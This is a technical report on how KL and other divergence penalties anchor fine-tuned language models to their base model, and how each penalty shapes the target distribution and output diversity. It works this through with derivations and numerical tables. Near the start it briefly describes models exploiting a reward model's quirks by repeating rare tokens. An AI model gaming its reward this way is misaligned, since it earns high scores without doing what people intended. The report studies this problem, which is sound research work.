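# Reverse KL, Forward KL and Other Divergences for Anchoring Fine-Tuned Language Models

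## Base models, rewards and the two directions of KL divergence

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a purpose, such as answering questions helpfully or solving mathematics problems. Often the training pursues a reward, a numerical score for each response. Training on the score alone can destroy much of what made the model useful, so developers usually add a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The penalty is a divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, whose value depends on its direction, from the new model to the old one or from the old one to the new. Many researchers suspect that the usual direction, reverse KL, is one reason why fine-tuned models give less varied answers, though others dispute this.

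This report treats a language model as a probability distribution over texts. Given a prompt, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one. Below, π₀ is the base model, which is the model before the fine-tuning in question and which many papers call the reference model. The fine-tuned model is π, which the reinforcement learning literature calls the policy. The base model may itself have been fine-tuned earlier. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the starting point is most often a model that developers have already trained to follow instructions.

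### Rewards and the penalty toward the base model

Two kinds of reward are most common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their preferences and then scores new responses during training. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for instance, trained its reward model to give a higher score to whichever of two summaries of the same post human judges preferred. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the responses, for example by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem and returning 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

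A learned reward only approximates what people want, and it is least reliable on text unlike anything the judges compared. Lambert describes models that learned to repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gave such text high scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which set the pattern for later work, used a penalty partly to keep the model in the range where the reward is valid. The penalty also encouraged varied outputs. In the experiments on writing style, the judges evaluated only style, so the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

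A perfect reward would not remove the need. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that if one response has the highest reward, the distribution with the highest average reward puts all its probability on that response. Better exploration does not help, since the collapse is the correct solution to the problem as posed. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty from the average reward:

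E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀)

Here E_π[r] is the average reward over responses sampled from the fine-tuned model, KL(π‖π₀) measures how far that model is from the base model, and β sets the weight of the KL term relative to the reward. Training tries to maximize the whole expression. At β = 0 only the reward counts, and as β grows, the optimal model moves closer to the base model.

The penalty for a sampled response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If fine-tuning has raised a response's probability from 2% to 20%, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the response needs about 0.23 more reward to offset the penalty. The same β can have very different effects on different models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates which β makes the ideal solution correct 90% of the time under a 0-or-1 reward.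 That β is about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it is right half the time.

With a 0-or-1 reward, the penalty also distinguishes between models that earn the same average reward. A model that always prints the same correct answer earns an average reward of 1, and so does a model that produces every correct answer in its original proportions. One of Dymetman's toy examples has five possible responses with base probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, of which the first three are correct. Keeping only the correct responses in their original proportions gives probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, at a KL of ln 2, or 0.69. Putting all the probability on the first response gives a KL of ln 10, or 2.30. With β = 0.1, the varied model scores 0.93 and the repetitive one 0.77. The reverse KL penalty is therefore the only term in this objective that favors variety,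 despite its reputation for reducing it.

How much protection the KL penalty gives depends on the setting. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found, in a theoretical analysis supported by experiments, that diversity kept falling without a KL term. Adding the term preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy, and it could hold learning back when the base model was weak. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 include a KL penalty, but many developers of reasoning models have dropped it. Their training runs are longer, and a program that checks answers is harder to exploit than a learned reward.

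### Two directions of KL

For two distributions P and Q over the same responses, the KL divergence is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)·log(P(y)/Q(y)),

with the sum running over all responses y. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Individual terms can be negative, but the sum cannot. The weights in the sum come from P, the distribution written first, and this is the source of the asymmetry.

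Let q be the distribution against which one compares the fine-tuned model. It may be the base model, or it may be a target distribution, one that the training is supposed to reproduce. Then:

- Reverse KL is KL(π‖q), the average of log π(y) − log q(y) over responses sampled from the fine-tuned model.
- Forward KL is KL(q‖π), the average of log q(y) − log π(y) over responses sampled from q.

Reverse KL is easier to estimate during reinforcement learning, which already samples responses from the model being trained. The estimate only requires computing the probability of those responses under the other distribution, q. Estimating forward KL requires samples from q, or a correction that allows samples from another distribution to be used instead. Lambert shows that ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of written responses, minimizes a forward KL. In this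 case q is the distribution of the data, and the usual training loss equals the forward KL plus a constant.

Reverse KL is infinite if the fine-tuned model can produce a response to which q gives probability zero, and forward KL is infinite if q can produce a response to which the fine-tuned model gives probability zero. If the fine-tuned model stops producing a response entirely, that response contributes zero to reverse KL, however common it was under q. Likewise, a response that q cannot produce contributes zero to forward KL.

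Standard language models never assign a probability of exactly zero to any finite sequence of tokens, so with the base model as q, neither direction of KL becomes infinite because of a missing response. A response's contribution to forward KL still rises steeply as fine-tuning pushes its probability toward zero, but each tenfold cut adds only a fixed amount, proportional to the response's probability under the base model. If that probability is 0.1, each tenfold cut adds about 0.23, compared with about 0.00023 if it is 0.0001.

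A natural target in RLVR is the base model restricted to correct answers, which gives every wrong answer a probability of exactly zero. Any ordinary language model gives wrong answers some probability. Dymetman concludes that reverse KL toward this target is infinite for every such model and so cannot be used to distinguish good models from bad ones, while forward KL remains usable.

These names follow a common convention, but not all papers use it. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use "reverse" and "forward" as above. They cite *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) for the finding that some training code may penalize forward KL by accident, but that paper calls the quantity reverse KL. Other writers call forward KL "inclusive" or the M-projection, and reverse KL "exclusive" or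 the I-projection. *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021) offers the mnemonic that forward KL concerns the full range of outcomes q allows, while reverse KL can restrict it. Here, the fine-tuned model always comes first in reverse KL and second in forward KL. Both are f-divergences, which average a convex function of the ratio π/q over samples from q.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

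Reverse KL is usually described as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. A mode is a peak of a distribution. A mode-seeking fit tends to match some peaks well and ignore others, while a mass-covering fit tends to put some probability everywhere the other distribution does. An example with only three outcomes can show both tendencies.

Suppose a model must fit the distribution (0.495, 0.01, 0.495), which has two equally likely outcomes with a rare one between them. The model can take only two forms, single-peak (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) or spread-out (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

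| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Single-peak (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Spread-out (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.36 | 0.91 |

Minimizing forward KL selects the spread-out model, and minimizing reverse KL selects the single-peak model. The third outcome adds 0.495 × ln(0.495/0.01), or 1.93, to the single-peak model's forward KL, because about half of the samples from q land on an outcome that the model almost never produces. No outcome adds nearly as much to the spread-out model's forward KL. The middle outcome adds ⅓ × ln(33.3), or 1.17, to the spread-out model's reverse KL, because the model produces it a third of the time although its probability under q is only 0.01. The third outcome barely affects the single-peak model's reverse KL, because the model gives it a weight of only 0.01.

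Neither answer is a good copy. If the middle outcome is a garbled response and the other two are good ones, the model chosen by forward KL gives a garbled response a third of the time, while the model chosen by reverse KL almost always gives a good response, and almost always the same one. Reverse KL does not favor the first peak over the third, since the mirror image (0.01, 0.01, 0.98) also scores 0.63. The starting point of training can determine which of the two it reaches, and *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* warns that gradient descent on reverse KL can settle on the worse peak when the peaks are unequal.

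The result also depends on how little probability q gives the middle outcome. If q is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and the two candidates stay the same, the spread-out model has a reverse KL of about 0.05 and the single-peak model about 0.81, so both directions select the spread-out model. Reverse KL leads to a single peak when covering several peaks would force the model to put substantial probability on outcomes that q makes very unlikely.

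*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, analyzes a mixture of components that do not overlap and a model that must match exactly one of them. The reverse KL from component i to the mixture is then exactly −log wᵢ, where wᵢ is that component's share of the mixture, so it is always lowest for the component with the largest share. With shares of 90% and 10%, the reverse KL is 0.11 for the large component and 2.30 for the small one. Forward KL is infinite for both, because each component gives zero probability to the other's outputs.

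The formula also shows that reverse KL penalizes collapse onto a single mode. *TMPO* (2026), on image-generating models, makes a common overstatement when it describes reverse KL as allowing such collapse "without penalty". The missing outcomes contribute nothing themselves, but their probability moves to the surviving outcomes, which then exceed their share under q, and reverse KL penalizes that excess. Abandoning one of two equal halves incurs a finite, modest penalty of ln 2, or 0.69, while a model that kept both halves in the right proportions would incur none.

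### The condition behind the example

The three-outcome example rules out that last possibility. Neither candidate equals (0.495, 0.01, 0.495), so both fit badly, and forward and reverse KL rank them differently. If that distribution were itself a permitted model, minimizing either KL would select it, because both are zero there and positive everywhere else.

Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) note in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* that if a family of models contains the target, every f-divergence reaches its minimum of zero at the target. Otherwise, the best model can depend strongly on the divergence chosen. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrate both cases with a target that has more than one peak. A bell curve, which has only a center and a width to adjust, settled on a single peak under reverse KL and stretched across the peaks under forward KL.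 A model with a separate probability for every outcome closely matched the target under both.

It is harder to say whether language models are flexible enough. GX-Chen and colleagues count large pretrained models as flexible. Dymetman stresses earlier results showing that, for some simple correctness checks, no standard language model can exactly match the base model restricted to correct answers. Dymetman also gives an example small enough to compute in full. Responses are three tokens long, each token is one of three symbols, and a response is correct if its first and last tokens match. The base model is correct about 35% of the time. The model in training must choose the third token based only on the second, so it cannot directly copy the first.

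Under forward KL toward the restricted base model, this handicapped model does best by spreading its probability widely, and it is correct only about 39% of the time. Training on the standard objective, which amounts to minimizing reverse KL toward a nearly identical target, gives the opposite failure, a model that is accurate but repetitive. At β = 0.2 it puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout, and at β = 0.1 it puts 97% on just one of them. The other six correct sequences, which have a different symbol in the middle, have about 49% of the probability under the target but almost none under the trained model. The three-outcome example showed the same two failures.

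Real language models are not so crudely limited, and a model can fit its target well without matching it exactly. Under Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, if the KL divergence between two distributions is δ, the probabilities they assign to any outcome differ by at most √(δ/2). A model with a KL divergence of 0.02 from its target is therefore off by at most 0.1 on the probability of any response, and it cannot have lost a peak that holds half the probability. *TMPO* presents this guarantee as an advantage of forward KL, but the inequality holds in both directions. The guarantee is little help with rare responses, because one with a probability of 0.001 could vanish completely and the change would still be well within the 0.1 limit.

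The shared minimum is where training would end if optimization were perfect, but divergences differ in how easy that point is to reach. When Dymetman changed the setup so that the model family contained the target, gradient-based training from the base model still collapsed at small β. The result also applies only to fitting a model to a fixed distribution. With a penalty toward the base model, the reward pulls the other way, so even a perfectly flexible model will not settle at π = π₀. Researchers often apply labels such as "mode-seeking" to these penalties anyway. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), for example, argue in *Beyond Reverse KL* for other penalties on the ground that reverse KL's mode-seeking behavior leads to low diversity.

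### Measuring what a model can still do

Much of the evidence on diversity comes from RLVR and uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a high k can bring it close to 1 even when p is small. Pass@k at high k therefore measures how many problems a model can still solve at all.

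Fine-tuning can raise pass@k for small k while lowering it for large k. For example, if a test has two problems, which the base model solves 30% and 5% of the time, its pass@1 is 17.5% and its pass@64 is about 98%. If fine-tuning raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@64 falls to 50% because the model can no longer solve the second problem.

Diversity collapse occurs when a fine-tuned model concentrates its outputs on a few of the acceptable responses. A falling pass@k is one symptom, but pass@k doesn't capture every loss of diversity. A model that solves every problem by the same method, or writes every poem in the same style, may score just as well on a test that requires only one correct answer. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) attributes the decline in pass@k to reverse KL's mode-seeking behavior, but it also reports a decline in models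 trained with no KL term, so reverse KL toward the base model cannot be the cause in those models.

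## A divergence can set the target or fit the model to it

The claim that reverse KL narrows a model's answers can refer to either of two divergences. One is the penalty toward the base model, KL(π‖π₀), in the training objective. Together with the reward and β, it determines the target distribution, which training would reach if the model could represent any distribution and optimization were perfect. The other is the fitting divergence, which compares the model with that target and determines how the model approximates it when it can't match it exactly. In standard RLHF both are reverse KLs, so they are easy to confuse. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the fitting divergence for lost diversity, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the target itself often has little variety.

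### From a penalty to a target

The standard objective, J(π) = E_π[r] − β·KL(π‖π₀), implicitly defines a target that developers never have to specify. This target can be derived in four steps.

1. Write the KL term as an average over the model's own responses, so that both terms are averages over the same samples: J(π) = E_π[r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y))].
2. Divide by β and move the reward inside a logarithm, since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β): J(π)/β = E_π[log(π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) − log π(y)].
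3. The product π₀·exp(r/β) does not generally sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Call its sum Z, and define p*(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.
4. Replace the product by Z·p*(y). This gives J(π)/β = log Z − E_π[log π(y) − log p*(y)], and the last average is KL(π‖p*).

Multiplying by β again gives

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖p*).

Z depends on the base model, the reward and β, but not on the model in training, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL from the model to p*. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* had mentioned this optimal distribution without deriving it. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) proved the equivalence in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. They proved it for unrestricted distributions, where the best choice is p* itself, and for a restricted family of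 models, where the best choice is the member with the lowest KL(π‖p*).

The equivalence also holds during training. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the gradient of J is exactly −β times the gradient of KL(π‖p*), so a step that increases J also reduces the KL.

The five-response example from the previous section shows how different the two KLs can be. The base model is right half the time, and β is 0.1.

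| Model | Average reward | KL(π‖π₀) | KL(π‖p*) | Score J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0 | 4.31 | 0.50 |
| Always the first correct response | 1 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0.77 |
| All correct responses in their original proportions | 1 | 0.69 | 0.00005 | 0.93 |

The base model has no penalty but is the farthest from the target. The highest possible score, β·log Z, is about 0.93, and each model's score is below that by 0.1 times its KL to the target.

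This identity means that if J is the right measure of a model, reverse KL to p* picks the best model in any family, and any other fitting divergence can at most tie. *Generalized Variational Inference* (Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas, 2019) proves the counterpart of this result in Bayesian statistics. Someone who prefers forward KL must therefore think that J ranks imperfect models wrongly. That is reasonable if they care about pass@k at high k, which J does not measure.

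### The Bayesian reading

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak and colleagues interpret p* as the result of updating on evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence, then rescales the products to sum to one. Here the base model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and dividing by Z rescales the products.

exp(r) can be a probability only if no reward is positive. Subtracting a constant from every reward can ensure this without changing p*. In one of their examples, the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, p* is then the base model's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive, and Z is the probability that a text sampled from the base model is inoffensive.

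A smaller β gives the evidence more weight. At β = 0.1, exp(r/β) is the tenth power of the original probability, which is the chance that ten independent judges would all find the text inoffensive. Suppose two texts are equally likely under the base model, and their probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.5. The target makes the first text 1.8 times as likely as the second at β = 1, and about 357 times as likely at β = 0.1.

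Only p* is the exact result of the update, and training finds an approximation to it. Statisticians call minimizing KL(π‖p*) within a family of manageable distributions variational inference. Knoblauch and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to 1975 work by Csiszár and by Donsker and Varadhan, which showed that Bayes' rule solves an optimization problem. The Bayesian posterior minimizes the average loss plus the KL to the prior. With −r/β as the loss, this is the RLHF objective with its sign reversed and divided by β. Without the KL term, the solution puts all its probability on the value with the lowest loss, just as reinforcement learning without a penalty collapses onto the best response.

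This view is useful in practice because it separates two ways to fail. The target may not describe what people want, or the model may approximate it badly. For a simple rule such as a ban on curse words, a developer can check the target without any training, by sampling from the base model and discarding the texts that break the rule. If the remaining texts are unsatisfactory, fitting the model more closely to the target will not help.

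Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account does not yet explain why, in experiments by Bai and colleagues, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the base model. The account also gives little guidance on how to choose β. A more basic doubt is whether the base model is a suitable prior. Knoblauch and colleagues point out that Bayesian inference assumes a prior worth taking into account. A base model's probabilities, however, largely reflect how often things appeared in its training text, so someone who wants all good answers to be equally likely has no reason to want p*, even if its derivation is sound.

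### The target as β approaches zero

With a 0-or-1 reward, exp(r/β) has only two possible values, exp(1/β) for correct responses and 1 for wrong ones. Because all correct responses gain the same factor, they keep their original proportions at every β, and only the balance between right and wrong changes. If the base model is right with probability a, the share of wrong answers under the target is

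(1 − a)·e^(−1/β) / (a + (1 − a)·e^(−1/β)).

For a base model that is right 10% of the time, this share is 77% at β = 1, 55% at β = 0.5, 5.7% at β = 0.2 and 0.04% at β = 0.1. As β approaches zero, the target approaches the base model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of its correct ones scaled up to sum to one. Kruszewski and colleagues prove this limit and show that the expression above equals the total variation distance between the target and its limit, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of responses.

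How small β must be depends on how often the base model solves the problem. At β = 0.1, the target is almost perfectly accurate on a problem that the base model solves 10% of the time, but wrong 82% of the time on one that the base model solves once in 100,000 attempts.

The filtered base model is also appealing because it has the lowest KL to the base model, −log a, of all the distributions that never give a wrong answer. Any other always-correct distribution c has a KL of −log a + KL(c‖p), where p is the filtered base model, so any departure from the base model's proportions among correct answers increases the KL.

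If β is exactly zero, however, all distributions that always answer correctly get the same score. Even when β is positive but tiny, their scores barely differ. In the five-response example, the repetitive model scores 0.16 below the maximum at β = 0.1 but only 0.0016 below it at β = 0.001. Kruszewski and colleagues similarly note that the reward term increasingly dominates the gradient as β shrinks.

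The distinction matters in practice because many RLVR runs use no KL penalty, so their objective does not single out the filtered base model. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, regularization is returning as models learn to use tools on a large scale, but it now limits drift from the distribution that generated the training samples. This constraint does not tie the target to the base model.

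### What RLHF and distributional control have in common

RLHF fits the model to its target with reverse KL, while distributional control uses forward KL. The two methods are often said to differ this way in general, but the difference doesn't extend to how they set the target.

Distributional control defines the target distribution before training. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) express constraints as averages over a model's outputs. For instance, every text must be about sports, and half must mention a female character. Many distributions p satisfy such constraints, and the method selects the one with the lowest KL(p‖π₀). It then trains a model to approximate p.

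In KL(p‖π₀), the new distribution comes first and the base model second, as in the RLHF penalty. RLHF's target, p*, solves the same kind of problem. Suppose p* earns an average reward of R. Any distribution that earned at least R with a lower KL to the base model would have a higher J than p*, which is impossible because p* maximizes J. So p* is the distribution closest to the base model among those with an average reward of at least R.

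In RLHF the developer sets β, which determines the average reward, whereas in distributional control the developer sets the required average of a feature and solves for the coefficient λ that produces it. With a single feature φ, such as whether a text mentions a female character, the target is proportional to π₀·exp(λφ). This is p* with φ as the reward and β = 1/λ. If half of the base model's texts have the feature and the developer requires 90%, then exp(λ) must be 9, so λ is about 2.2 and β is about 0.45. As the required average approaches 100%, λ goes to infinity and the target approaches the base model filtered to texts with the feature.

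A KL-penalized reward can reach a distributional target such as "half of all outputs mention women". Once the developer has solved for λ, λφ is an ordinary reward for a single text, and RLHF with that reward and β = 1 has the same target as distributional control. Korbak and colleagues, in their paper proving the equivalence, describe the RLHF target as implicit and restricted in form, and they argue that a reward for single texts cannot express a demand about half of all outputs. Nobody can judge from one text whether such a demand is met, and distributional control does make the target easier to specify.

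Inconsistent terminology adds to the confusion. Khalifa and colleagues call the KL from the target to the base model "forward KL" in a caption, but elsewhere in the paper they call the KL from the trained model to the base model "reverse KL", even though both put the new distribution first and the base model second.

RLHF and distributional control differ mainly in how they fit the model to the target. RLHF minimizes KL(π‖p*), and distributional control minimizes KL(p‖π), but either target could be used with a different divergence. Go and colleagues classify methods by how they construct the target and how they approximate it. Their training method can use any f-divergence to fit a model to any target whose probabilities can be computed up to a constant factor.

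### Why a forward-KL penalty is not forward-KL fitting

Reversing the KL penalty to encourage mass-covering behavior changes the target but does not make the fitting divergence a forward KL. The objective becomes E_π[r] − β·KL(π₀‖π), and its target is p(y) = β·π₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where the constant Λ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of this objective is not the gradient of a forward KL toward any fixed target, except in trivial cases such as a constant reward. Their proof assumes that such a target exists and solves for it. The solution depends on π, so the target would change whenever the model did.

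A short calculation shows what the objective minimizes instead. A model π falls short of the best possible score by

β·Σ π₀(y)·g(π(y)/p(y)), where g(t) = t − 1 − log t.

The forward KL to the same target is Σ p(y)·g(π(y)/p(y)). In both sums, g is zero where the model matches the target and grows without limit as the model's probability for a response approaches zero. But forward KL weights each response by its probability under the target, while the penalized objective weights it by β times its probability under the base model, which equals (Λ − r(y))·p(y).

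The effect can be large. With a base model that is right half the time, a 0-or-1 reward and β = 0.1, Λ is about 1.05. The factor Λ − r is then about 0.05 for correct responses and 1.05 for wrong ones. If a correct and a wrong response are equally likely under the target, halving the probability of the correct one increases the loss about a twentieth as much as halving that of the wrong one. With forward-KL fitting, the two increases would be equal. A forward-KL penalty favors covering the base model's responses, including its mistakes.

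GX-Chen and colleagues describe the penalty as determining both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes. To choose the two separately, a developer therefore needs an explicit target instead of a penalty.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one of the simplest methods in use, is a form of forward-KL fitting. Developers sample answers from the base model, discard the wrong ones and train on the rest with the ordinary supervised loss. The remaining answers are samples from the filtered base model, so for each prompt the method minimizes forward KL toward the same distribution that RLVR approaches as β goes to zero. Kruszewski and colleagues derive this correspondence and note that the base model may produce few correct answers and that a model can overfit to a fixed pool of them. Their derivation omits a factor that affects how much each prompt counts in training.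 If developers draw the same number of samples for each prompt and keep every correct one, a prompt that the base model gets right half the time counts fifty times as much as one it gets right 1% of the time.

The table below lists the target and the fitting divergence of each method.

| Method | Target | Fitting divergence |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the usual KL penalty | Proportional to π₀·exp(r/β) | Reverse KL |
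| RLVR with a small positive β | Close to the base model without its wrong answers | Reverse KL |
| RLVR with β = 0 | No unique target, since all always-correct distributions tie | None; training maximizes average reward |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | The base model without its wrong answers | Forward KL, estimated from a finite pool of samples |
| Distributional control | The distribution with the lowest KL(p‖π₀) that meets the constraints | Forward KL |
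| Reward with a forward-KL penalty | β·π₀/(Λ − r) | Neither KL; a sum with base-model probabilities as weights |

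## How each penalty reweights the base model's behaviors

The usual reverse-KL penalty gives each response a target probability of π₀·exp(r/β)/Z, and a forward-KL penalty gives it β·π₀/(Λ − r). Both targets are the base model's probability times a multiplier that depends on the response's reward. The same is true for all f-divergences, with a partial exception for total variation. The choice of penalty therefore determines how the multiplier changes with reward, and so how much the probabilities of the base model's good, mediocre and harmful responses rise or fall.

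### The general solution

An f-divergence depends on the ratio u(y) = π(y)/π₀(y), the number by which fine-tuning has multiplied a response's probability. To compute the divergence, apply a convex function f with f(1) = 0 to every ratio and average the results over samples from the base model:

D_f(π‖π₀) = Σ π₀(y)·f(u(y))

A response whose probability has not changed has a ratio u = π/π₀ of 1 and adds nothing to the divergence. Reverse KL has f(u) = u·log u, because π₀·u·log u equals π·log(π/π₀). Forward KL has f(u) = −log u. Go and colleagues note that swapping the two distributions in any f-divergence gives another f-divergence, so the family contains both directions of each divergence.

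With D_f as the penalty, the objective is E_π[r] − β·D_f(π‖π₀). Its optimum follows in four steps.

1. Write everything in terms of u. The objective becomes Σ π₀(y)·[u(y)·r(y) − β·f(u(y))], and the new probabilities π₀·u must sum to one.
2. Introduce a constant λ that acts as a price per unit of probability. (It has nothing to do with the coefficient λ in distributional control.) The problem then splits into a separate one for each response: find the u ≥ 0 that maximizes u·(r − λ) − β·f(u).
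3. Set the derivative to zero, which gives f′(u) = (r − λ)/β. The multiplier is therefore u = (f′)⁻¹((r − λ)/β).
4. If (r − λ)/β lies below the slope of f at zero, no positive u solves this equation. The expression in step 2 is then highest at u = 0, and the response loses all its probability.

λ takes the value that makes the new probabilities sum to one. This value depends on the prompt, so the same reward can lead to different multipliers on different prompts. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) states this general solution, including the cut to zero, and identifies it as the unique optimum when f is strictly convex, meaning that its graph has no straight segments.

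λ has to be inside the inverse function. Wang and colleagues first write the solution as π₀·(f′)⁻¹(r/β)/Z, where the constant Z divides the whole expression. This is correct for reverse KL, because an exponential turns a shift into a factor, but not in general. Adding 1 to every reward raises every model's score by 1, so it cannot change which model is best. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about rewards that differ only by a constant for each prompt. Yet for other divergences, adding 1 changes the proportions in the formula with Z. In the version with λ, which Wang and colleagues use for their main theorem, λ also rises by 1 and the proportions stay the same.

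Papers also scale f differently, so their values of β are not directly comparable. Some define chi-squared with (u − 1)² and others with half of that, so a β of 0.17 under the first definition has the same effect as 0.34 under the second.

### The multiplier for each penalty

In the table, s stands for (r − λ)/β, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is defined as twice the textbook quantity, as in the papers by Wang and colleagues and by Go and colleagues.

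| Penalty | f(u) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u·log u | exp(r/β)/Z |
| Forward KL | −log u | β/(λ − r) |
| Jensen-Shannon | u·log u − (u + 1)·log((u + 1)/2) | eˢ/(2 − eˢ) |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 1 + (r − λ)/(2β), or 0 where that is negative |
| Total variation | ½·\|u − 1\| | 1 within β of the best reward, 0 further below, and more than 1 only for the best responses |

Under reverse KL, the multiplier on a behavior's base-model probability depends exponentially on its reward. Each drop of β in reward divides the multiplier by e (about 2.7), and each drop of 2.3β divides it by 10.

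Under forward KL, a response's multiplier falls much more slowly at low rewards. The constant λ, written Λ in the previous section, exceeds the best reward by at most β. A response whose reward is twice as far below λ as another's has half the multiplier, so going from a bad response to a terrible one reduces the probability only a little further.

Jensen-Shannon's multiplier combines the shapes of reverse KL's and forward KL's. When a reward is far below λ, eˢ is tiny and the multiplier is close to ½eˢ, which is exponential like reverse KL's. When a reward is high enough for eˢ to approach 2, the denominator approaches zero and the multiplier grows without bound, as forward KL's does when r approaches λ.

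The chi-squared multiplier is linear in the reward until it reaches zero. As long as no response has reached zero, λ is the base model's average reward, so a response with that reward keeps its probability. A response gets zero probability once its reward is more than 2β below λ.

Under the total variation penalty, moving one percentage point of probability from some response to the one with the highest reward raises the average reward by 0.01 times the difference between their rewards, and raises the penalty by 0.01β. If the difference exceeds β, each point moved improves the objective by the same amount, so the optimum moves all of that response's probability to the highest-reward response. If the difference is smaller than β, the response keeps its base-model probability. When several responses tie for the highest reward, the objective does not determine how they share the added probability,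 because f is piecewise linear.

The α-divergences between the two KLs have power-law multipliers. The squared Hellinger distance, with f(u) = (√u − 1)², is halfway between the KLs, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) lists its multiplier as 1/(1 − s)². This multiplier is inversely proportional to the square of the distance of s below a constant, while forward KL's is inversely proportional to the distance itself. Wang and colleagues number the family in the opposite direction from this report, with reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1.

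### Which behaviors can disappear entirely

Whether training under a penalty can remove a behavior depends on the slope of f at zero. Forward KL prevents removal because −log u goes to infinity as u goes to zero. The reason is less obvious for reverse KL, because a response to which the model assigns zero probability contributes nothing to it.

Suppose a model has dropped a response completely, and we restore it to a small fraction u of its base probability. The loss in reward is proportional to u. The restored response also adds u·log u, weighted by its base probability, to the divergence. This term is negative for small u, so the penalty falls. The reduction in the penalty per unit of restored probability is β·log(1/u), which is 23β at u = 10⁻¹⁰ and grows without limit as u shrinks. However bad the response is, this reduction outweighs the lost reward when u is small enough, so the optimum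 never gives the response zero probability.

With chi-squared, the slope at zero is −2, so restoring probability to a response reduces the penalty by at most 2β per unit. A response that falls short of λ by more than 2β is therefore not worth restoring at all. The same reasoning applies to total variation, where the slope is −½.

Wang and colleagues express this as the requirement that zero lie outside the domain of f′. Reverse KL, forward KL, Jensen-Shannon and the α-divergences between the two KLs satisfy it, while chi-squared and total variation do not. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) describe penalties that satisfy it as a barrier that keeps every probability positive. Their method of training on preference data, like that of Wang and colleagues, relies on this barrier, so they add a KL term to chi-squared to provide it. Any positive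 weight on the KL term is enough for their guarantees.

The barrier guarantees very little in practice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum under a KL penalty gives every action a nonzero probability and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is sound, but it allows probabilities as small as 10⁻⁴⁰, and a behavior that the model will never show has not been preserved. A real model also won't reach the exact zeros of a chi-squared target, because standard language models give every finite text some probability. Training would keep lowering the probability of the unwanted response without making it zero.

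### Four answers under each penalty

To see how much the shapes matter, suppose the base model has four possible answers to a prompt: a common good one (probability 0.50, reward 1), a rare good one (probability 0.05, reward 1), a mediocre one (probability 0.40, reward 0.5) and a harmful one (probability 0.05, reward 0). The base model's average reward is 0.75. In the table below, β is set separately for each penalty to bring the average reward to about 0.96.

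| Model | β | Common good | Rare good | Mediocre | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.0500 |
| Reverse KL | 0.2335 | 0.837 | 0.084 | 0.079 | 0.0012 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.368 | 0.837 | 0.084 | 0.077 | 0.0022 |
| Forward KL | 0.1 | 0.840 | 0.084 | 0.071 | 0.0047 |
| Chi-squared | 0.17 | 0.836 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0 |

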